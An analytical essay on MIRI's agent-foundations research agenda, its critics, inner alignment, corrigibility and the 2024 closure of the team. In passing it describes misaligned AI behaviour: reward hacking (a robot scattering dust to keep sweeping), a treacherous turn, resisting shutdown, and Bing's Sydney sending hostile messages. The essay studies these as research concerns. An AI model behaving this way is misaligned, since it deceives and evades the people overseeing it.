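The critic answered that a network's important properties come mostly from its data and training environment, because the architectures are simple and general. Developers could therefore limit a system's power by limiting what it learns from. The critic saw nothing to fear from an AI that had only played Atari games, but worried more about one that had read the internet. The critic wanted researchers to test systems inside simulations, work out which circuits in the human brain produce empathy, love and altruism, and copy and improve them. The resulting AI would be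 only roughly aligned, about as well as people are with one another. The critic admitted that testing might need so many resources that a dangerous architecture would exist before it was finished.

Bensinger thought an AGI only as aligned as a human would remove nearly all of the world's existential risk, but he did not expect anyone to have one in time. He thought that people could reach almost any practical goal in computer science with enough time, including robustly aligned deep networks. But he imagined that the first developers of AGI would have at most a few years to carry out a pivotal act before somebody else's system caused a catastrophe. He thought humanity could study human altruism at leisure after the pivotal act. Another participant was cautiously optimistic that researchers could complete that study in years, not decades, and mostly before AGI.

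By this point the argument was about deadlines, and it no longer mattered who had been right about Go.

In another LessWrong discussion, a critic said Yudkowsky had also bet against neural networks in his hiring, by choosing people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy and ignoring neuroscience and early deep learning. Someone replied that MIRI had hired these people to ask what people would want from an AI if they could build one, and what would prevent them from getting it, rather than to work out how to create AI. The critic largely accepted this, but thought MIRI might have missed an opportunity to study neural networks and how human brains come to care about other people. The critic had still always considered MIRI's research a reasonable bet for at least one team, in case neural network enthusiasts were wrong.

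One of Yudkowsky's defenders remembered him as believing that neural networks could work someday, and that this would be bad because people would find it extremely hard to make black boxes safe enough to trust with great power. The defender had followed the deep learning literature much more closely than Yudkowsky had, and thought this was why Yudkowsky was slower to see that the field had changed. But the defender still considered the worry about opacity sound, and quoted Neel Nanda, who has overseen much research on the insides of neural networks, as saying that "we do not know what deep learning neural networks do".

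The 2013 strategy conversation supports this account, since Yudkowsky objected to learned components that chose policies, not to neural networks as such. Muehlhauser even thought machine learning would probably be part of the quickest route to AGI. So MIRI had not ruled out learning systems, although Yudkowsky misjudged which method would reach the milestones. The agenda did not depend on his forecast, because Soares and Fallenstein chose its problems for their generality. But the forecast probably did affect what else MIRI worked on. If MIRI had expected neural networks to win, it would presumably have started studying them before 2016.

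### Goals that nobody wrote down

Developers train a network by choosing a score, such as how well the network predicts the next word or how highly people rate its answers. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network, a little at a time, to improve the score. The finished network need not contain any representation of the score, so developers can specify the score exactly and still not know what the network will pursue, if it pursues anything.

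Some of the agenda's mathematics assumes this difficulty has already been solved. In the shutdown problem, the programmers give the agent a utility function, and the agent maximizes exactly that. In 2013 Yudkowsky also expected somebody to code an AI's meta-utility function explicitly. Critics are right that developers who train networks have no step in which they write such a function into the AI.

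In the machine learning agenda of 2016, well before language models became famous, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI asked how people could align advanced systems that resembled the learning systems of the day. One of their eight topics was how a system could notice that its training examples leave a question open and ask a person about it. Another was how people could judge the work of a system more capable than they are. They also proposed research on "mild optimization", which means pursuing a goal without pushing it to the extreme. A group committed to building maximizers would have had little use for such research. But MIRI did not settle on trained networks either, and the engineering programme it began in 2017 looked for an alternative to the usual way of training them.

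*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, is about how a network's objective can differ from the one used to train it. Training is a search for a network that scores well. Hubinger and his co-authors asked what happens if that network also searches, looking through possible plans for one that does well on an objective of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Suppose developers train a robot to clean, and it ends up with the objective of sweeping dusty floors as often as possible. It will score well in training, because sweeping cleans the floors. Once in use, it may scatter the dust again so it can keep sweeping. Inner alignment means getting a network's own objective to match the one its developers used in training.

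In this paper, a MIRI researcher and his co-authors dropped the assumption that developers can write a goal into an AI. They kept much of the older picture, though, since a mesa-optimizer by definition contains an explicit objective and searches for ways to achieve it.

Alex Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) attacks the vocabulary behind that picture. Turner, an alignment researcher, used to rely on that vocabulary himself. He took his title from an essay in which Yudkowsky criticized people for giving meaningful names to nonsense. He also quoted an old memo about AI research that mocked programmers for calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The memo warned that such a programmer may mislead a lot of people, most of all himself. It advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

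Turner thinks that alignment researchers make the same mistake with words such as "agent", "utility", "optimal" and "mesa objective". "Objective" can mean the score that training improves or something inside the AI that strongly controls its choices, and people shift from one meaning to the other. Turner thinks that reward changes the AI during training and that the AI probably won't try to get more of it, although the word suggests something the AI wants. Another of his examples is the discount rate, a setting that makes later rewards count for less in training. People assume that the trained AI will discount the future in the same way when it judges its own plans, which presupposes that it has one formula for judging them.

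Turner believed much of the case for AI accident risk amounted to "a set of subtle word games". He said in the comments that these had probably wasted about 3,000 hours of his life. He also found it odd that people worry about "goal-directed optimizers", admit they aren't sure what those are, and decide to work on deconfusion. A shorter version on his website, *danger of suggestive terminology*, leaves out the accusation of word games but keeps the remark about deconfusion.

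Several readers agreed that the words mislead people but denied that the case for risk depends on them. One asked Turner about an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how trained AI might come to pursue reward. Turner thought the argument depended heavily on the word "reward", and that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals that a trained system might have. The reader disagreed, and thought the argument would be just as good with "reward" replaced by "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Another reader was confident of using "expectation" to mean a weighted average and not a feeling of anticipation, but accepted that some people might confuse the two. This reader wanted Turner to criticize bad arguments and leave the terminology alone.

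Turner's complaint does little to undermine the agenda's theorems. The paper on the shutdown button defines "utility function" exactly, and its proofs would be equally valid if Soares and his colleagues had called the function G0034. The term becomes misleading when someone applies the theorems to a network on the grounds that developers trained it with rewards. Applying them requires evidence that the network chooses actions as the theorems assume.

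One commenter defended the people who wanted to do deconfusion. The concept of a goal-directed optimizer came from academic theories such as decision theory and AIXI. These theories describe part of reality but have well-known open problems, so the commenter thought it quite reasonable to be both worried and confused. Someone replied that researchers could keep the concept in mind while working on something else. It is easy to defend the claim that people will eventually have AI systems that act autonomously to complete tasks. It is much harder to show that these systems will have the particular internal structure that older alignment theory described, and the replier thought the theory depended on that structure.

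These two participants agreed about more than they had expected. Suppose training gives an agent a drive to look after dogs, which certain situations trigger, and a separate drive to collect diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs at work, it may end up with fewer diamonds and less to spend on dogs, so it could serve both drives better by reorganizing itself. The sceptic accepted that many such agents would end up as something like expected-utility maximizers, but argued that they would choose a utility function to serve the drives they already had. They would reject a function if they could foresee an absurd result, such as a universe full of tiny objects that barely resemble dogs or diamonds. The other participant replied that the agent might choose badly, or choose a function that suited the agent but not people.

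In this account, the agent writes the utility function at the end. Yudkowsky's 2013 plan was nearly the reverse. The programmers would have written the function first, then built the rest of the machine to preserve it.

### Grown or crafted

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that modern AI is "grown, not crafted": an opaque training process produces it, and nobody designs it the way programmers design ordinary software. They treat this as a reason to expect AI to have strange values that people can neither predict nor control. Collier points out that Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI. He argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If that is right, she argues,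 how people built the system beforehand makes no difference, and it is unclear why the book discusses present-day AI at such length.

Collier also thinks that growing AI might make it less alien. Developers train the most capable systems on human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have harmed their users, the reasons have been easy to understand. Flattery, for example, keeps people engaged, which makes the product more profitable. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona known as Sydney, sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist whose marriage it had tried to break up, but developers have since made such open hostility very rare. Collier does not assume that the techniques they used will work on much more capable systems, but she objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use the faults of existing AI as evidence without mentioning that developers have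 found ways to correct some of them.

A LessWrong commenter replied that Collier had misunderstood how the argument changed. The commenter described the argument as having two layers. The older layer consists of difficulties that even a careful designer would face. An AI might not keep its goals as it learns to think better. Its search for explanations of the world might also be systematically biased, for instance if one of the hypotheses it considers contains an optimizer with its own aims. The commenter said that enough understanding and careful design would solve these problems, that agent foundations was aiming at this, and that MIRI had worked for a while on architectures it hoped would solve them.

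The commenter argued that growing an AI through deep learning makes inner alignment problems almost unavoidable and leaves the older difficulties in place. This made Yudkowsky more pessimistic, because training puts another step between what engineers do and the goals a superintelligence ends up with. The commenter also argued that the older difficulties don't require an AI to improve itself explosively, since its goals could shift through the kind of reflection on how to think better that people do all the time.

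In *contra collier on iabied*, a LessWrong discussion of her review, Collier accepted that her most extreme wording about self-improvement was "not accurate". But she still held that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically different from earlier systems.

The two-layer answer explains how Yudkowsky could fear both crafted and grown AI without contradicting himself. A crafted AI might lose the goal its designers gave it, while a grown one might never have had the goal they wanted. Collier's point about human writing addresses only the newer layer, since a system that starts with fairly human values could still change them on reflection.

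The answer is less helpful to the agenda, however. If careful design was supposed to solve the older difficulties, and developers build AI with little such design, then they still face those difficulties and have mostly lost the planned way of solving them. The commenter also described agent foundations as work on architectures, which is closer to the design claim than Bensinger or Manheim would have liked.

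### Would the theory describe a trained network?

In 2017 Dewey, of Open Philanthropy, published an assessment of HRAD with rough probabilities. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for the research. In the version he found most convincing, people who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes when they design one. In that version, even a minor mistake in an advanced system could be catastrophic, and by then people might be unable to intervene. Dewey agreed, for most of MIRI's reasons, that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, but he doubted that better theories of the same type would help.

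Dewey called HRAD a "complete axiomatic approach". Its researchers would look for axioms that fully describe some aspect of good reasoning and ideally show that no other description is more satisfying. He put the chance that such results would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark after the figure. He had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. If a network learns to predict its inputs, a theorist might be able to describe it as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but Dewey suspected that this would not help anyone understand how the network works or might fail. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, which he thought was a much weaker recommendation than MIRI's for HRAD.

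The research also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers about five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found particular papers novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested to Dewey and his colleagues that HRAD had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work.

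Dewey considered whether AI researchers were ignoring HRAD because of a communication problem, since MIRI was outside the universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He thought something like that had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though he was fairly sure it was a very significant advance. But AI researchers had shown much more interest in corrigibility and value specification, which were also in the agenda. That made it less likely that they were ignoring HRAD only because it came from MIRI.

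Given these doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible, if little other alignment research took place. He then halved this to about 10% because he thought it fairly likely that other research would leave HRAD with little to add.

Dewey favoured an alternative called "learning to reason from humans", which drew on Christiano's work. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that people had demonstrated or approved of, so a very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn to check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or an action might do serious harm. Dewey quoted Christiano's comparison of good behaviour to a point surrounded by a massive crater, where a system that lands anywhere in the crater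 will do things like ask the user what to do, and will gradually move towards the right behaviour.

Dewey also thought that if developers did need HRAD's kind of understanding, earlier and less dangerous systems would probably fail in some informative ways. He made an exception for a "treacherous turn", in which a very capable AI behaves badly only once it can get away with it.

Soares replied that Dewey had summarized the reasons for HRAD decently, but he revised the part about catastrophic mistakes. He was worried about seemingly small decisions early in the design process that make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning, which has caused security holes in programs ever since.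 Soares did not expect AGI code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought that if a careful project failed, it would most likely be because the team couldn't build AGI at all, or because they could easily see that their system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in time.

He also gave little weight to AIXI's lack of practical influence. AIXI combined ideas that the field was already using, he wrote, so it added little for anyone who knew them. He preferred his earlier comparisons with Shannon, Turing and probability theory, and expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in machine learning, much as Bayesian justifications already were.

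Despite the low probability he gave it, Dewey was keen to support at least some of the research. Few others would fund it or do it, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a real difference if the work did turn out to matter. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the research mattered, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

Developments since then have mostly supported Dewey's doubts about applicability. A large part of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. Developers still train neural networks, so the same reasoning would give a lower figure today. His alternative has had a mixed record. Systems learn a great deal from human writing and feedback, but developers also train them on whether their answers are correct, which can reward steps that no person has approved.

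Yudkowsky would probably object to testing HRAD by whether its formulas describe a real network. In a Slate Star Codex comment, he denied that MIRI assumed all AI would be logical. He said its researchers had assumed away all but one of the big obstacles to work on that one by itself. He wrote that they studied the tiling problem in formal logic "in full knowledge that logic does not well represent real life". They chose the problem because they could state it exactly but did not know how to solve it, even though any AI that reflects on itself ought to find it easy.

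That is a fair description of the method, but it means the results are valuable only if the isolated obstacle remains when researchers add back the details they left out. They have to check this separately for each problem.

In 2026 the leading AI systems are large neural networks that developers train first on text and other data and then by reinforcement learning. People increasingly use them as agents that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, including some of the work of building later models. These agents don't require a proof before they act, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for them in its original form. But people and AI systems still need grounds for trusting a successor whose choices they can't check one by one, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were trying to isolate.

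Ontology identification arises when researchers try to find out which parts of a network's model of the world correspond to the words in an instruction. Value specification arises whenever a training score leaves out something the operators care about. Developers also run many copies of one network at once. If one copy has to decide whether to cooperate with another, its situation is close to the agenda's game between identical programs, except that the copies may have received different inputs and may choose partly at random.

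Corrigibility is still a practical concern, but the shutdown theorems would apply to a trained agent only if it weighed staying on against shutting down roughly as a maximizer would. An agent might also resist shutdown for a simpler reason, such as a habit of finishing its tasks.

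## How does each reading change the verdict on the agenda?

Someone who thinks MIRI meant to build a maximizer will look for one, or at least a design for one. Someone who thinks the agenda rests on a forecast will check whether advanced AI behaves as predicted. If the maximizer was only a model for exposing problems, the agenda succeeded to the extent that other people can use the concepts it produced.

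The agenda failed by the design standard. Nobody has built an aligned AI from its results or turned them into a design that an engineer could start work on. Even the logical induction algorithm, the most complete of those results, is too slow to be useful. The lack of a design is a serious failure for Yudkowsky, who said in 2013 that MIRI's mission was to build a Friendly AI, but it matters less for Soares and Fallenstein, who set out to provide understanding.

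The forecast standard gives no clear result yet. The tests that Mazeika and colleagues ran on language models partly support the forecast and partly count against it. The forecast is mainly about systems far more capable than people, so current models can't settle it. Even if the forecast proves correct, the agenda will deserve little of the credit, because the forecast comes from coherence arguments and not from the theorems that MIRI's researchers proved.

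MIRI's rivals did better on a different question, whether anyone would need new theory to build AGI. Paul Christiano and others thought existing methods might be enough, which they called "prosaic AGI", and they wanted safety researchers to work on those methods. A recent LessWrong retrospective on the alignment field is otherwise very critical of that group, but its author, who now works on agent foundations, accepts that the prediction has held up. Developers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Soares had always thought this could happen, but it meant the theory would have to arrive quickly to be useful.

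### What MIRI gave up, and when

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the engineering programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". He was not judging the agent-foundations agenda. By failure he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main effort. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

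MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* likewise presented the cutback as applying only to the research directions MIRI had described in 2018. When a LessWrong user wrote that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that work on the agenda and on embedded agency was continuing.

The agent-foundations work continued for another three and a half years but did not grow. In a strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI reported that its agent-foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and that it had not tried to expand the team. It also said that policy and public communication would now probably come before research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that priorities had changed because MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier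 AI development for a very long time.

That June, MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's managers had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, but decided it was best to part ways. Abram Demski put it more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. He had lost much of that year's research time to the discussions before the decision and to looking for work afterwards, and was asking for donations on Patreon.

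The research continues elsewhere. Demski and two co-authors published their tiling theorems in 2025. Vanessa Kosoy posted lectures on statistical learning theory on LessWrong in October 2025 and a paper on predicting sequences in April 2026, both indexed under agent foundations. The research group Dovetail hopes to make powerful AI safer through foundational mathematics about the nature of AI agents, according to its mission statement in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*.

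Not everyone who works on agent foundations thinks it should be the priority. *My research agenda in agent foundations* is by a researcher who believes that one more person would usually do more good by slowing AI down, but who is much better suited to theory. The researcher also sees no path to success through a single AI that works out human values and then optimizes the universe for them, the kind of machine the design claim attributes to MIRI.

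### Too little time, or the wrong ideas?

MIRI's own explanation is mostly about time. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, about as long as the agenda had existed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Money does not seem to have been the problem, because MIRI had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 and said it hadn't needed to raise more for some time.

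Lack of time does not seem to fully explain why MIRI let the team go, because MIRI now campaigns for a halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, and a halt would give theorists the time they lacked. A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a halt would not fund research on the problems people would need to solve during it. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it themselves. He thought it was good that the research existed.

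So MIRI's leaders doubted the research as well as the schedule, and Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted what any present-day researchers could achieve. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, both think people should not attempt technical alignment with their current cognitive ability. They would rather humanity enhance its intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. On this view, the agenda's questions could be the right ones and still be too hard for anyone now alive. The commenter who had asked about funding anticipated this answer and pointed out that those smarter people would presumably benefit from having as much earlier work as possible.

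If MIRI ran out of time, its ideas may still be sound, and people who expect AGI later than MIRI does, or who expect AI to speed up theoretical research, have a reason to carry on. One person drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, so that the research would be ready if AI systems became able to help, and later helped the team look for a new home. If the theory was wrong, more time would only produce more theorems about the wrong thing. If the problems were too hard for the people working on them, MIRI's withdrawal is evidence about how hard alignment is, but little evidence about whether maximizers were a good model.

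A commenter on the 2024 update questioned whether slow progress was informative at all. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed their own lines of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest, until Einstein abandoned the idea. The commenter worried that MIRI was too attached to its own framing of the problem, and was inferring from its difficulties that everyone else's efforts would fail too. This is a good reason for other people to keep trying, but a poor defence of the agenda, because if shared assumptions held the field back, the agenda's assumptions were among them.

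A researcher whom MIRI used to fund made a related complaint in a comment on a postmortem of the alignment field. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The researcher thinks they were wrong, because any serious approach to alignment will need a mathematical theory of agents. In this account, MIRI made important progress but could have done much more if it had been better organised, more open to outside views, and more willing to use existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory instead of inventing its own tools. The researcher has a similar programme to defend, and so has an interest in blaming MIRI instead of the approach. Still, the criticisms are specific, and the researcher notes that outside reviewers had told MIRI much the same years earlier.

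### Was it a good bet?

The retrospective gives the most favourable verdict. It says that science advances when people develop new concepts that together replace an old way of understanding a subject, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims for this. It is therefore the only part the author would promote without reservation. The retrospective also reports a logic professor's opinion that a 2013 paper on truth in probabilistic logic, by Christiano and others, belongs in every logic textbook. This praise is second-hand, and it is for a contribution to logic, which may not make any AI safer.

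In the comments, Wei Dai objected that MIRI itself had planned for a small team to build a self-improving AI. The author answered that the plan "failed gracefully" because its first step was to solve agent foundations, so a team that got stuck there would never reach the dangerous part. Companies that spend heavily on systems they don't understand have no such safeguard.

This describes what happened fairly well, since MIRI did get stuck and no dangerous machine resulted. But the safeguard works only if people know they are stuck. A team that wrongly believed it had finished the theory would have gone on to build the machine, and Wei Dai counted such hidden mistakes among his main worries. MIRI also started its engineering programme in 2017 with most of the agenda's problems still open, although that programme was partly a search for better foundations.

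Theory could also do harm by helping people build AI faster. Another commenter asked what discovery in agent foundations would be useful for alignment but not for capabilities, and someone else suggested that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical work had made it possible to understand what AGI was. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. The retrospective's author believed that conceptual progress helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, but admitted to having mostly intuitions about why and called this a gap in the argument.

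Other critics doubted that there is a theory to find. One thought intelligence is probably too complicated for a physics-like theory, which would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. To this critic, even studying human intelligence more closely looked more relevant. The author replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or living things before Darwin. The author conceded that some fields do stay messy, but argued that someone who doesn't understand a subject can't easily tell whether it is one of them. Another participant added that very little effort has gone into finding a physics-like theory of intelligence compared with deep learning.

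These replies show that a simple theory is possible, but not that it's likely, because a list of successful simplifications leaves out the subjects that nobody managed to simplify.

An early contributor to the field, whom the paper on programs that read each other's source code credits with its main result, gave one of the less enthusiastic verdicts. This contributor sees little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI that companies are now developing, calls the work "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy", and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves money. Someone can hold this view and still accept that MIRI was trying to understand agents. The contributor doubts that the understanding applies to present-day AI, and under the idealization claim the agenda counts as safety research only if it does.

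### Corrigibility and embedded agency in later work

One way to find out whether other people can use the agenda's concepts is to check whether the arguments in later papers depend on them. If a paper could have used another word for a concept without changing anything else, it has borrowed only the name.

Some later research builds on the work on corrigibility, and some mainly borrows the term. Goldstein's defence of shutdown-seeking AI uses the earlier analysis, since it is largely a response to the warning about manipulation. Thornley's work on preferential gaps gives designers a possible way around the shutdown theorems. Mazeika and colleagues used the word "corrigibility" for a test of language models' opinions that doesn't depend on any of the theorems.

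Researchers also disagree about exactly what corrigibility is. In a 2025 online discussion, Donald Hobson observed that an empty Python terminal already seems corrigible, because it does whatever its user tells it to in Python. He felt the example was missing something, but found it hard to draw the line between a neat programming language feature and a corrigible AI.

Embedded agency has had more mathematical descendants, two of which MIRI singled out in 2020. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a physical situation, instead of being fixed from the start. Garrabrant uses this to work out what it means for one agent to be part of another. Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is about a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the true one, which is the position of any agent smaller than its world. Both frameworks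 change the mathematics to deal with difficulties that Demski and Garrabrant had described.

So these researchers made real use of the concept, but MIRI employed or funded several of the people involved. Their work also moved away from the textbook maximizer. Demski said in 2020 that his argument against utility functions reflected what he considered a quite important shift in perspective in some recent agent-foundations research.

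Inner alignment was the idea that spread furthest, and it became part of the field's ordinary vocabulary after the 2019 paper by Hubinger, Garrabrant and their co-authors. One commenter on the retrospective credits theoretical safety research, more than machine learning, with the concepts of inner misalignment and deception. According to the retrospective, it is now hard to appreciate how new it once was to suggest that a trained system could have goals of its own. But people can understand and test that idea without knowing any of the agenda's theorems.

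The agenda has partly succeeded by the idealization standard. It helped give a much larger field some warnings and terms, but only specialists took up most of the mathematics.

### Can deconfusion fail?

If MIRI's aim was to become less confused, it's unclear what would count as failure. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tries to explain why the field looks so strange from outside. Scientists normally check theories against observations, while mathematicians can study any axioms they like. Altair wants to understand something in the real world, but works almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He finds it hard even to imagine a useful experiment. The powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet, creating them would be dangerous, and he thinks existing AI models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. He hopes the right concepts and theorems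 will eventually help people build safe optimizers, so design remains a distant goal for at least one of MIRI's successors.

Altair's main comparison is with the theory of computation, which he says Alan Turing worked out so that people could build better computers. Two readers corrected him, saying that, as they understood it, Turing's theory answered a problem in pure mathematics and his practical work on computers came later. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The corrected history is still encouraging for theorists, because it shows that a theory can turn out to be useful to engineers even if nobody intended it to be. But it is no longer an example of what Altair hopes to do, which is to deliberately work out a theory in time for a machine that people are about to build.

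An anonymous reply to Altair argued that without experiments he could never discover that his mathematics was about the wrong thing. People remember the elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number that did not. The critic thought Altair had plenty to experiment on, since humans are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can test current AI models cheaply. The critic questioned why a theory of agents that can't explain either should be expected to describe the first AGI, which Soares himself expected to be a mess of badly organised parts. The critic wanted the theory to explain which aspects of a mind's behaviour resemble an agent's, and thought this would require data.

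Another participant, aysja, objected that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that many important concepts began with thought experiments, including Einstein's ideas about simultaneity and Galileo's about relative motion. The critic answered that those theories earned acceptance only after scientists had tested and corrected them.

Altair conceded part of this. He said he had not meant that he avoided all contact with reality, and that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic. Once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for ways to apply it. But he had no such theory yet after more than three years of work, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more.

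Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which physicists find hard to test because its distinctive effects appear at energies nobody can reach. Altair replied that he was trying to understand agency in general and wanted to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell said he would like to see some of those predictions.

Cole Wyeth, the AIXI researcher, predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from the simplicity-weighted distribution that Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses, given only examples in the prompt and no extra training. Apparently they are. The prediction is about real systems, although Wyeth called its link to theory very loose. Its success supports Solomonoff's theory, which the agenda took as a starting point, rather than any of the agenda's own results. It also leaves open whether language models maximize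 anything, because it is only about how well they predict.

The best answer is that deconfusion can fail, provided that researchers say beforehand which questions they expect to answer. The agenda did this to some extent. Two years later, "Logical Induction" gave a precise criterion for the question about logical uncertainty. The agenda's question about how an agent should treat programs similar but not identical to itself still seems to have no agreed answer after more than ten years.

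Agreement between people who work separately is another sign of success, and it requires no experiments. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Turing defined computation in very different ways. Their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which helped convince others that they had found the right concept. Decision theory has not reached this kind of agreement if MIRI's own best theories still fit together as badly as they reportedly did in 2018.

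Researchers also need to set a date by which they expect results. The commenter who brought up the ether thought that progress on deconfusion may look to outsiders like somebody "doing some weird thing over there" until a breakthrough makes sense of it. That may be true, but it would mean that no number of years without results could count against a project. MIRI's leaders had a deadline because they thought AGI was coming, and by 2024 they no longer expected the work to meet it.

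A question may be answered well and still have little to do with AI. Logical induction met the agenda's requirements. Showell also asked for a prediction about a real system, but the one Wyeth could offer came from Solomonoff's theory.
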